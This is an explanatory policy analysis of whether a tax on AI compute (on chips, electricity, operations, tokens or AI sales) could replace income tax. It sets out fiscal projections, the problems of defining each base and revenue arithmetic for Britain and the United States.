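| Capital's share (α) | Labour's share | Tax rate that raises most, if ε = 0.5 | Ceiling, as share of output | Revenue at a 34% rate, as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
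| 1/3 | 67% | 75% | 50% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 83% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 3% |

These ceilings are theoretical limits that no sensible government would aim for. In the top row, a tax of 75 per cent would halve how much people work and reduce output by more than a third, so the government would take half of a much smaller economy. The formula also rests on strong assumptions: a single flat tax rate, a fixed stock of capital, a fixed tax on consumption, and logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Fixing the stock of capital keeps the algebra simple, but it is an odd assumption for an AI boom.

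The ceiling determines how far labour's share could fall before Britain could no longer raise its present revenue from labour. With ε at 0.5, Britain could in principle keep raising 18½ per cent of GDP from labour until labour's share fell to about 20 per cent, but the tax rate would by then have to be 91 per cent. Voters would presumably reject the increases long before that. The more realistic danger is that rates stay the same and revenue falls roughly in line with labour's share.

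### A smaller share of a larger economy

Total wages can rise even as their share of output falls. In an economy with an output of £3 trillion and a wage share of 40 per cent, wages total £1.2 trillion. If AI raised output by half and reduced the wage share to 30 per cent, total wages would rise to £1.35 trillion, and the tax on them would rise too. If the share instead halved to 20 per cent, output would have to double to keep total wages at £1.2 trillion.

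Output is more likely to double over a longer period. To double by April 2032, it would have to grow by about 14 per cent a year, roughly nine times the 1.5 per cent that the OBR expects over the long term. To double over the 45 years from 2030–31 to 2075–76, it would have to grow by 1.6 per cent a year, barely above the OBR's figure. In the OBR's scenario of a severe shift away from labour, wages fall from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP over those 45 years. So even in that scenario, total pay after inflation ends up almost exactly where it began.

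Even if pay held steady, however, the government would face pressure to spend more. In an economy twice the size, people expect better hospitals and higher pensions, and nurses' pay has to compete with what others earn. Korinek and Lockwood add that a government concerned about inequality would want other sources of revenue even if wages grew in absolute terms, because the owners of capital would be getting richer faster than everyone else.

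### Income that does not come from work

Income tax can also keep raising revenue if wages disappear, because it applies to other income. HMRC's *Personal Incomes Statistics 2023 to 2024* (2026) put taxpayers' total income at £1.53 trillion. Employment accounted for 70.8 per cent of it and self-employment for 7.0 per cent. The rest, more than a fifth, was not pay for current work. Pensions made up 13.9 per cent of the total, and property, interest, dividends and other income made up 8.2 per cent.

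Another HMRC publication, the *Income Tax Liabilities Statistics*, seems to contradict this, but it counts private and state pensions and rent as "earnings". The 92.4 per cent of income tax it attributes to earnings in 2025–26 is therefore a poor measure of how much depends on work. It attributes another 5.8 per cent to dividends and 1.9 per cent to savings interest.

Pensioners are a growing part of the total. The number of taxpayers aged 65 or over rose from 7.1 million in 2021–22 to an estimated 10.2 million in 2026–27, according to IFA Magazine's *New HMRC figures show over 65s paying tax hits 10 million*. The consultancy LCP calculates that more than seven in ten pensioners now pay income tax. The main cause is the combination of a frozen tax-free allowance and a rising state pension, neither of which is related to AI.

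If all pay from work vanished tomorrow and nothing else changed, income tax would still raise roughly £50 billion, before any tax on rent. Young reports that HMRC expects £19.8 billion from dividends and £8.2 billion from savings interest in 2026–27. Pensions came to about £210 billion in 2023–24, and would yield about £21 billion at an average rate of 10 per cent, which is close to what basic-rate taxpayers pay on their income as a whole. The total from income tax is about £340 billion, so it would lose some 85 per cent of its yield, though it would still be one of the larger British taxes.

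The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Investment income is taxed as the top slice of a person's income, so without a salary beneath it, much of it would fall into lower tax bands. Part of the tax on pensions is also circular, because the government pays the state pension. But if AI turned wages into profits, dividends would grow, possibly by a lot.

In the United States, the individual income tax also covers capital gains, which a boom in AI shares would increase. But investors owe the tax only when they sell, and the top federal rate on assets held for more than a year is 20 per cent plus a 3.8 per cent surcharge, compared with 37 per cent on wages. If the owner dies before selling, the gain up to that point is never subject to income tax, because the heirs are treated as having acquired the asset at its value on the date of death.

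### What fiscal forecasters expect

The most relevant official projection for Britain is in the OBR's 2026 report. Its central assumption is that labour's share stays roughly where it has been since the mid-1980s, a period that includes the arrival of computers and the internet. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the labour force and assist another 30 per cent. In the scenario where wages halve as a share of GDP by 2075–76, total tax falls from about 38 per cent of GDP to just under 35 per cent, nearly 4 points below the baseline. This is because 20 per cent of GDP moves from a tax rate of 46 per cent to one of 27 per cent, which reduces revenue by 3.8 per cent of GDP.

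The OBR describes this scenario as near the upper end of what economists have modelled, and it would come more than forty years after Blomfield's deadline. But the scenario also assumes that existing taxes will cover the new profits. The OBR lists offshore gains and higher spending on the unemployed as separate risks.

American forecasters mostly estimate how AI would affect the national debt. Their results look more optimistic than the OBR's largely because they include faster growth, which the OBR's scenario leaves out. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from an official projection that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. In its mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, everybody's income rises in proportion, and debt in 2056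 is 39 percentage points lower than projected.

Hardly any of that improvement comes from tax. Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 of the 39 points to government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 to higher revenue relative to GDP. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let public services and retired people fall so far behind, and if it spent more to prevent this, much of the gain would disappear.

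The most disruptive scenario in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and the economist Elena Spatoulas Patel, has twice as much extra productivity growth, 6 per cent fewer workers, and all the additional income going to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Debt falls most in this scenario, to about 126 per cent of GDP, more likely because of the faster growth than because income shifts to capital. Doubling the productivity boost lowers debt by only 10 more percentage points, which suggests that the lost jobs and the light taxation of capital offset much of the benefit. Gordon and Patel note that if the government taxed the gains to capital owners at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its present share of GDP.

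Other American models also find that job losses reduce the gain. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a simple model from the Budget Lab at Yale, based on predictions by economists and technologists. In that model, debt levelled off as a share of the economy only with strong growth and no mass unemployment. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, describes an estimate by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve that AI could cut the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it would cause puts more than half of that at risk. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* includes less obvious costs, such as those from longer lives and higher defence spending, but finds that the growth rate matters far more than anything else.

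Ieong and colleagues have the most pessimistic results. They simulated an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under six scenarios. Total revenue over ten years ranged from roughly flat to 15 per cent lower, and the loss reached 28 per cent once the cost of supporting displaced workers was included. These are ten-year totals, so the loss in the final year could be considerably larger. If the 15 per cent shortfall built up evenly from nothing, revenue in the tenth year would be about 30 per cent lower. That would be a fiscal crisis, but the government would still collect most of its present taxes.

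None of these projections is as extreme as Blomfield's. Applying the OBR's rates to a 90 per cent fall in the wage share, from 40 to 4 per cent of GDP, gives a rough estimate of his scenario. Tax would fall by nearly 7 percentage points, to about 31 per cent of GDP, if all the lost wages became profits that Britain could tax. If Britain could not tax half of those profits, the loss would be almost 12 points, nearly two thirds of what income tax and National Insurance raise together.

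## What exactly a compute tax would charge

To replace that much lost revenue with a compute tax, a government would have to define in law what it was taxing. Blomfield's wording leaves that open. The tax could apply at any of several stages, from the factory that makes a chip to the customer who pays for an answer. The choice of stage determines who is billed, who measures the taxed activity, and which uses of AI go untaxed.

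### From robots to tokens

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, traces the compute tax to a 2017 proposal by Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, to tax robots. In an interview printed in Delaney's *Bill Gates* (2017), Gates said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax on it. If a robot takes over, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level".

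A robot has no salary, however, so somebody would have to decide what it would have earned. Gates ran into the problem of defining a robot in the same interview, when he mentioned the screens where restaurant customers place their own orders and asked "what do you call that?" Nine years later, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A broad definition would include dishwashers and combine harvesters, and a narrow one would leave out the software that Blomfield expects to replace lawyers.

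A legislature could instead charge employers for the jobs they automate. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, think this would be fairly easy to apply to a warehouse that installs robots and dismisses hundreds of people, but much harder to apply to a law firm that buys AI tools and hires fewer trainees. A new company that never employed anyone would have no lost jobs to count, so it could undercut the older firm without paying the charge.

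South Korea avoided having to define a robot by reducing an existing tax break instead of creating a tax. In August 2017 its government announced smaller tax deductions for companies that invest in automation, and the change became known as a "robot tax", the term used in Yoon (2017), *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*. The law already had to specify which equipment earned the deduction. Slashdot's *South Korea Moves Towards The World's First 'Robot Tax'* quotes a report that companies could deduct 3 to 7 per cent of such investment and that the government planned to cut this by up to two percentage points. The eventual cut for large firms was deeper, from 7 per cent to 3 per cent in 2018, according to ITIF (2026). A study summarised by ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, found that South Korean industries reduced their robot installations by 28 per cent compared with their Japanese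 counterparts, and that the average effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero. This method can raise only limited revenue, since a government can withdraw a tax break only once.

In August 2026, Gates returned to the subject and proposed taxing AI tokens as well as robots. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he wanted the tax to slightly slow the move away from human labour and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He also wanted to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. These aims are much more modest than replacing income tax, which Blomfield predicts. The exemption would be hard to write, because most of what a government could measure doesn't show what the AI is used for.

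### The candidates

The fullest list of options is *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. Ramzanali groups them by who would pay: taxes on data centres, on chips, on data, on AI companies and their products, and on employers who automate, followed by general reforms such as a VAT or a wealth tax. By a generous count, about ten of the 34 are compute taxes in Blomfield's wide sense. The rest include a fee for data centres' water, a tax on data brokers and higher taxes on capital gains. Ramzanali writes that policymakers do not lack options for taxing AI, but such a long list also suggests that nobody has found one measure of AI use that everybody accepts.

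| What the tax applies to | Who gets the bill | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Customs declarations and invoices |
| Installed capacity | Data centre owners | Grid connections or lists of equipment |
| Arithmetic operations | Whoever runs the chips | The operator's own logs |
| Electricity | Data centre operators | Electricity meters |
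| Tokens | AI companies | The AI companies' billing systems |
| Price of AI services | AI companies or their customers | Sales accounts |
| Robots | Employers | Employers' equipment records |

Whoever gets the bill may pass it on through higher prices, so the second column shows only who writes the cheque.

### Chips, servers and capacity

Advanced AI chips are easy to tax. Few companies make them, each costs thousands of pounds or more, and Britain imports nearly all of those it uses, so customs officers could charge the tax at the border. But a chip tax would fall on buying compute, whereas Blomfield wants to tax the work compute does. Revenue would surge during a data-centre building boom and drop when the boom ended, even if the chips ran day and night. Companies would pay nothing on chips they had installed before the law took effect.

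The law would also have to distinguish AI chips from other chips. Today's AI chips developed from the graphics processors used for video games, and a good gaming computer can run a small language model. The United States faced this problem with its export controls. In 2022 it restricted exports of chips above certain speeds, Nvidia made slightly slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government tightened the limits. A fixed tax per chip would encourage a similar redesign, because companies could make fewer, larger chips. Some AI processors already join two pieces of silicon in one package, and Cerebras sells one about as big as a dinner plate.

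A tax set as a percentage of the chip's price avoids having to count computations, but the tax per unit of work falls as chips improve. If next year's chip does twice the work for the same price, the tax per unit of work halves.

Any tax on hardware also falls on people who have nothing to do with chatbots. Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’* mentions drug discovery, fraud detection and weather forecasting among the uses that a compute tax could make more expensive. Exempting them as "not really AI" would be hard because the distinction is disappearing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for instance, now runs an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one. An exemption would therefore have to depend on the purpose of the work, which is not yet settled when a chip passes through customs.

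A yearly charge on capacity would bring in steadier revenue than a tax on purchases. It would resemble business rates, which British firms pay on their premises in good years and bad. The simplest measure is the megawatts a data centre can draw, because officials can check it against the grid connection. But a charge on megawatts would also fall on servers that store photographs, send email and run payrolls. Measuring processing speed instead would largely spare storage, though inspectors would need an up-to-date list of the chips in every building. On either measure, an owner who kept spare machines for emergencies would pay as much for them as for busy ones.

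### Operations and electricity

A government could tax use more directly by charging for each calculation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the form computers use for decimals. Irwin and colleagues call a FLOP tax one of the most serious alternatives to their token tax. They note that regulators already use operation counts, for example in the European Union's AI Act, which applies stricter rules to models that took a very large number of operations to train.

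A rough count is enough for a regulatory threshold, but not for a tax bill. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips average 40 per cent of that speed. In a day they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, so they would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ after 29 days. If the true average were 30 per cent, they would pass it ten days later and the same rules would apply, but a tax bill based on 40 per cent would be a third too high. The obvious source for the correct figure is the operator's own logs, and the operator would have a reason to understate it because it pays the tax.

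Operations also differ in size. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length of the numbers typically lets a chip do about twice as many operations a second. Unless the law weighted each kind of operation differently, switching to shorter numbers could increase the tax on a machine without increasing its useful output.

The most important objection for a finance ministry is that gains in efficiency would reduce the tax's revenue. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website. If its maker gets the same code from half the operations, the FLOP tax halves, although the code displaces just as much human work. Gordon and Patel make a similar point about taxes on training, whose base shrinks as companies learn to train models with less computation. Blomfield's prediction requires a tax that grows as AI takes over more jobs, and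 a tax on operations would do that only if use grew faster than efficiency.

Electricity has the same weakness but is far easier to measure. Utilities already meter it and charge for it, and neither the AI company nor the chip designer can redefine a kilowatt-hour. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, a bill in the US Congress would tax the electricity of data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. One megawatt can run several hundred of the newest AI chips, but many data centres that run no AI also exceed that capacity, including some that serve banks or stream films.

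Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal is narrower. Wamhoff and colleagues describe it as a fee on large data centres that support AI systems. But one building can run both AI and other computing, sometimes on the same machines on the same day, and its electricity meter records only the total. That total includes cooling, so an operator in a hot place would pay more for the same AI output. Wamhoff and colleagues also warn that utilities do not monitor the power that some data centres generate on site. This is one of the easier gaps to close, because a government can require meters on private generators.

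### Why the token is an unstable unit

Tokens are much closer than electricity to what customers buy, but unlike a kilowatt-hour, a token depends on each company's own software. Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a foreign name may be several. Developers build their own tokenizers, so the same page can come to different numbers of tokens in different models. Anthropic's *Pricing* says the count also varies with the language and type of content.

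Token counts for the same text can also differ between models from one company. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, Willison ran the same documents through the new model's tokenizer and its predecessor's (*What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026).

| Document | Tokens, Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens, Sonnet 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | +42% |
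| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | +33% |
| The same, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | +1% |
| A computer program of 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,113 | +27% |

Under a fixed charge per token, moving to the new model would have raised the tax on the English text by 42 per cent and on the Chinese text by almost nothing. A Spanish speaker would pay 42 per cent more tax than an English speaker on the same declaration.

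Willison's English result also exceeds the "up to 35%" that Anthropic gave for the tokenizer it introduced with an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Large-scale data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, support Willison. Summerville's analysis of the data, *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that customers who switched to Opus 4.7 used 32 to 45 per cent more tokens for the same amount of text. Their costs rose by only 12 to 27 per cent for all but the shortest requests, largely because many of the extra tokens were discounted.

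Anthropic made that change when tokens weren't taxed, and it increased the count. A token tax would give every company a reason to cut text into fewer, larger tokens. Irwin and colleagues are not very concerned, because they think more efficient tokenizers would save energy, and they would set separate rates for different model families and languages. Wamhoff and colleagues are more worried, because Congress would be taxing a quantity that private companies control. Their objection is stronger if the tax is meant to fund a state, because a tax authority that had to revise its rates after every new model would always be a little behind.

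A government could prescribe its own counter instead. OpenRouter already has one, which counts every four basic English characters as one token and every other character as a token of its own, whatever the model. Companies couldn't manipulate this count in the same way, but a Greek sentence would come to roughly four times as many tokens as an English sentence of the same length. The rule also provides no way to count a photograph or a minute of speech.

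Many models now work through a problem in a long private draft before they answer, and this hidden reasoning uses tokens. Two 200-word answers can therefore use very different numbers of tokens. The software firm Apidog explains that the output price for Claude Fable 5 covers everything the model generates, including its reasoning. Outsiders cannot count tokens they cannot see. Irwin and colleagues accept that a company could understate its token count to the authorities, and much of their audit scheme is meant to prevent this.

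Holtz-Eakin went further, telling Bloomberg that digital data "can be multiplied, divided, rearranged" without limit, and that a government that can't identify the base of a tax is in trouble. This is too pessimistic about counting tokens, because AI companies count billions of them every day and customers pay the bills. That count is good enough for a contract that either party can refuse, but a tax needs a unit that means the same thing for everybody, and tokens do not provide one. Leddy reports that a bill in the House of Representatives defines them as "discrete units of data", which also describes bytes.

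### A fixed charge or a percentage

Even if everyone agreed on the count, token prices would still vary enormously. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens for input (what the customer sends) and $40 for output. Output costs $80 in a faster mode, and input that the system has recently processed and stored costs $0.20, so the highest price for this one model is 400 times the lowest. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its price for V4-Pro output in August from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, which is still far less than Anthropic charges.

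A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would affect these prices very differently:

| Type of token | Price per million | Increase from a $1 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, output, fast mode | $80 | 1.25% |
| Fable 5.2, output | $40 | 2.5% |
| Fable 5.2, input | $8 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, output, peak hours | $3.96 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, output, other hours | $1.98 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, input | $1 | 100% |
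| Fable 5.2, stored input | $0.20 | 500% |

Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed taxing large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process, but Bloomberg pointed out that he did not say which fraction. If the unit is a token, a tax of a tenth of a cent would come to $1,000 per million tokens, or 25 times the price of Fable 5.2's output. Even a hundredth of a cent per token would be two and a half times the price.

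The alternative is to charge a percentage of the price, as Irwin and colleagues would with their token tax. The gap in revenue between the two methods grows as AI gets cheaper. If a country uses 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, a fixed charge of $1 per million and a 10 per cent tax would each raise $100 million. If the price then fell tenfold and use rose twentyfold, the fixed charge would raise $2 billion and the percentage tax $200 million.

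| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, before tax | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens used per year | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| Sales, before tax | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue from $1 per million tokens | $100 million | $2 billion |
| The fixed charge as a share of the price | 10% | 100% |
| Revenue from 10% of the price | $100 million | $200 million |

In the second period, the fixed charge would raise ten times as much as the percentage if use were the same under both. But it doubles the price customers pay, so some would use less AI, and $2 billion is too high. If the lower price caused the whole twentyfold rise in use, then use varies with the price to the power of −1.3, because 10^1.3 ≈ 20. With the fixed charge, the price including tax falls from $11 to $2, a factor of 5.5, so use rises only about ninefold (5.5^1.3 ≈ 9.2) and the tax raises about $920 million.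 That is still more than four times what the percentage raises, but the country uses less than half as much AI as it would with the percentage, where the price including tax falls tenfold, from $11 to $1.10.

A fixed charge per token and a percentage tax would also burden different customers. Imagine two firms that each spend $1 million a year on tokens before tax. One buys Fable 5.2's output at $40 per million to draft legal advice. The other sorts old records overnight with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose input costs $0.50 per million if the customer can wait for results. A charge of $1 per million tokens would cost the first firm $25,000 and the second $2 million, while a 10 per cent tax would cost each $100,000. The fixed charge is lightest, relative to spending, on the expensive models, which are the most likely to compete with well-paid professionals. A tax meant to replace the revenue from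 those professionals' salaries should be heaviest on these models.

A percentage has the opposite weakness, because revenue can fall while use grows. If use in the example had risen only fivefold, sales and the tax yield would both have halved. How much this matters depends on how fast prices fall. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief says token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years, and warns that a fixed charge would become confiscatory. A fall that steep can only apply to the price of matching an older model's ability, since the prices of leading models have changed much less. Anthropic lists output at $75 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, and $20 for Opus 5.5, while DeepSeek's prices have recently risen. But even Anthropic's slower decline would nearly quadruple a fixed charge as a share of the price.

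### The price paid for AI services

A tax on sales could use the accounts companies already keep, and the law would not have to define a token. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested such a tax at 3 per cent of the revenue from model use, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But the law would have to define an AI service. A company that sells office software with a built-in assistant for £20 a month would have to declare how much of the £20 pays for the AI, and it would want that share to be small to reduce its tax. An accountant who uses AI to prepare a tax return is selling a tax return, so the sale might not count as an AI service at all.

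Billing is already moving away from a simple price per token. Subscribers pay Anthropic a monthly fee, so the tokens they use have no individual price. Developers who rent its ready-made agents pay for tokens, plus $0.08 for each hour an agent runs and $10 per thousand web searches. Customers who buy through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplaces get a bill that lists only "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each. If a law taxed only tokens, companies could charge less for tokens and more for agent hours.

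Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the House bill, has tried to block this kind of manoeuvre. In May, Casar's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) proposed measuring both tokens and the computing power behind them. By August he had settled on taxing the value of the tokens or the revenue from AI sales, whichever is higher. He told the New York Times, in an interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), that this would stop companies from gaming the definition of a token. It is a sensible safeguard, though officials would still have to value tokens that a company gives away or includes in a subscription.

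The proposals also differ on whose use to tax. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt what businesses buy, for reasons like those behind VAT refunds. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg that his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. In Blomfield's account, wages are lost when firms buy AI instead of employing people, so a tax aimed directly at that substitution would have to include business use. A tax that exempted business use could recover the lost revenue only from households, which would have lost much of their pay.

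Finally, a tax on sales misses AI that nobody sells. When Google uses its own model to summarise search results, the person searching pays nothing. A bank can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers, so no AI company bills it and there is no price to tax. Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosted models as a core unsolved problem for their tax. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would owe the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Someone would then have to prove why the bank hired fewer people, the same difficulty Wamhoff and colleagues found with the law firm. A tax on chips would apply to the bank whatever its reasons for hiring fewer people, but it would also apply to the weather forecasters.

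## How much a compute tax could raise

Even a well-defined compute tax could replace income tax only if it raised enough money. Blomfield's prediction doesn't include the replacement rate, which is the compute-tax rate that would bring in as much as the taxes it replaces. This is roughly the revenue needed divided by the tax base. For example, a government that needs £100 billion from a base of £500 billion has to charge 20 per cent.

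Based on the increases reported in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), British income tax raises about £338 billion a year and National Insurance about £202 billion. In the United States, the individual income tax raises about $2.7 trillion a year and payroll taxes about $1.7 trillion. The calculations below mostly use income tax alone because Blomfield named that tax. Including National Insurance and payroll taxes would increase the revenue to be replaced to about £540 billion in Britain and $4.4 trillion in the United States.

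If fewer jobs were lost, the government would lose less tax revenue, but it might also have to support the people who lost their jobs. AB, a magazine for accountants, estimates that Britain would lose about £266 billion a year in employment taxes if half of all workers lost their jobs. Paying every working-age adult £400 a month would cost roughly another £200 billion a year.

### How buyers' response limits the revenue

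Dividing revenue by the base assumes that people buy as much AI after the tax as before. A better formula lets them cut back:

revenue = t × B × (1 + t)^(−η)

Here t is the tax rate, B is what buyers would spend without the tax, and η (eta) measures how strongly they respond to price. If sellers pass on the whole tax, a 20 per cent rate multiplies the price by 1.2. If η is 1, use falls by a sixth, and a base of £500 billion yields £83 billion instead of the £100 billion it would yield with no fall in use.

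| Tax rate | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% of B | 18% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 71% | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| 300% | 300% | 150% | 75% | 49% | 19% |

If η is above 1, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 / (η − 1) and falls at higher rates. With η at 2, revenue peaks at a rate of 100 per cent, which raises only a quarter of the original base, B. With η at exactly 1, buyers spend the same total whatever the rate, so revenue approaches B but never reaches it. In that case, no rate can replace income tax if the government needs more than B.

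Economists have not settled on a value of η for AI, so the estimates below assume it is 1 wherever the response to a tax matters. A 20 per cent tax then raises a sixth of the base, so the base has to be six times the revenue needed. Britain would need a base of about £2 trillion, two thirds of its national income, and the United States would need one of $16 trillion, about half of its national income.

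### Electricity

*Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020* (Shah, 2026) matched electricity meters to 242 data centres and found that they used 4.5 terawatt-hours (4.5 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, 2 per cent of the electricity that Great Britain took from the grid. The figure includes data centres that run no AI and leaves out those that companies run for their own use. To replace British income tax, a tax on this electricity would have to be about £75 per kilowatt-hour, on top of the roughly 25 pence that British businesses pay for the electricity.

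That comparison is a little unfair, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute and could feasibly be taxed at several times its price. But £75 per kilowatt-hour is still far too much. An advanced AI chip, including its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts and rents for a few pounds an hour. The tax would add more than £110 to that hourly price.

The British tax base should grow quickly. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, told a parliamentary committee that it expected data centres to use just over 20 terawatt-hours in 2030. Oxford Economics' *Powering the UK Data Boom* (2025), a report for the nuclear industry's trade association, forecasts more than 26. At 26, the tax would still have to be £13 per kilowatt-hour to replace income tax, or nearly £20 for an hour of one chip's time. Both forecasts may be too high. NESO estimated that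 data centres used 7.6 terawatt-hours in 2023, based on their capacity and an assumption about how heavily they use it, but Shah's meters showed 4.1.

American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, according to a research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). A tax on that electricity would have had to be about $15 per kilowatt-hour to replace the individual income tax. The report cites a federal projection that data centres will account for 6.7 to 12 per cent of national electricity use by 2028. At 12 per cent, the required tax would drop to around $5 per kilowatt-hour.

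Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is a trillion kilowatt-hours, so raising $1 trillion would require a tax of $1 per kilowatt-hour. British and American income tax together raise a little over $3 trillion. If those two governments could tax every data centre on Earth and keep all the revenue, they would need to charge about $3 per kilowatt-hour to replace it. That might roughly double the cost of running an AI chip. Such a tax is conceivable, but it would replace income tax in only two of the world's nearly 200 countries.

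### Investment

Spending on new data centres is a much larger base. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, by Fortune's count in October. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) gives a figure of roughly $700 billion for the largest data-centre companies.

Congress would have to tax the companies' $740 billion of spending at 365 per cent to replace the American individual income tax, and at nearly 600 per cent to replace payroll taxes as well, assuming the tax did not reduce that spending. With η at 1, no rate would raise enough, and a 20 per cent tax would raise $123 billion, less than 5 per cent of what the individual income tax brings in. Even that estimate is generous, because the $740 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and a good deal of construction outside the United States.

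*The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026) uses a wider measure, total AI spending, which reaches $1.4 trillion in 2027 in one optimistic scenario. Even if the government took all of it and nobody changed their behaviour, the money would not cover the federal budget deficit, let alone replace an existing tax. Michel works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most new taxes, but this arithmetic does not depend on his politics.

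For Britain, an upper limit on investment is easier to work out than a current figure. NESO forecasts that 5.2 gigawatts of data centres will be connected by 2030. If Britain built all of that from scratch in four years and filled it with AI chips, at the common industry estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, it would invest around £49 billion a year. A tax on that investment would need a rate of about 700 per cent to replace income tax.

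### Sales

Adding up AI companies' sales can count the same money twice. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic rents chips from a cloud company, both companies record revenue, although the customer has paid only once. An alternative is to estimate what the equipment should earn.

Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, modelled a data centre that cost $1 billion and takes in $220 million a year. *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel, 2026) uses this model to test a proposed tax. The four big companies invested roughly $230 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. With this year's plans, the total is about $1.4 trillion. If all of that investment earned revenue at the rate in Walczak's model, it would bring in about $300 billion a year.

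This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is too high in some respects, because much of the equipment bought in 2026 is not yet running and some of it serves customers who want storage or ordinary computing. It is too low in others, because other companies are also building, AI chips go out of date faster than most data-centre equipment and so have to earn back their cost sooner, and AI developers add their own margin to what they pay for chips.

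A tax on $300 billion of AI computing sales would need a rate of 900 per cent to replace the American individual income tax, assuming the tax did not change what buyers bought. If British customers accounted for 5 per cent of those sales, which is more than Britain's share of the world economy, they would spend about £11 billion. British income tax raises about thirty times that.

### How fast the bases would have to grow

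The prediction is for 2032, so it should be judged on how much the tax bases could grow as well as on their size in 2026. The last column of the table gives the annual growth each base would need from the date of its figure to 2032 for a 20 per cent tax to replace income tax. This assumes that η is 1 and that the revenue target stays at today's level. The electricity bills assume a price per kilowatt-hour of 25 pence in Britain and 10 cents in the United States.

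| Tax base | Size | Rate needed now, if use did not fall | Yearly growth needed for a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British data centres' electricity bill, 2024 | £1.1 billion | about 30,000% | 155% |
| American data centres' electricity bill, 2023 | $18 billion | about 15,000% | 113% |
| Four companies' investment, 2026, for US income tax | $740 billion | 365% | 67% |
| AI sales worldwide, 2026, for US income tax | about $300 billion | 900% | 94% |
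| AI sales in Britain, 2026 | about £11 billion | about 3,100% | 139% |

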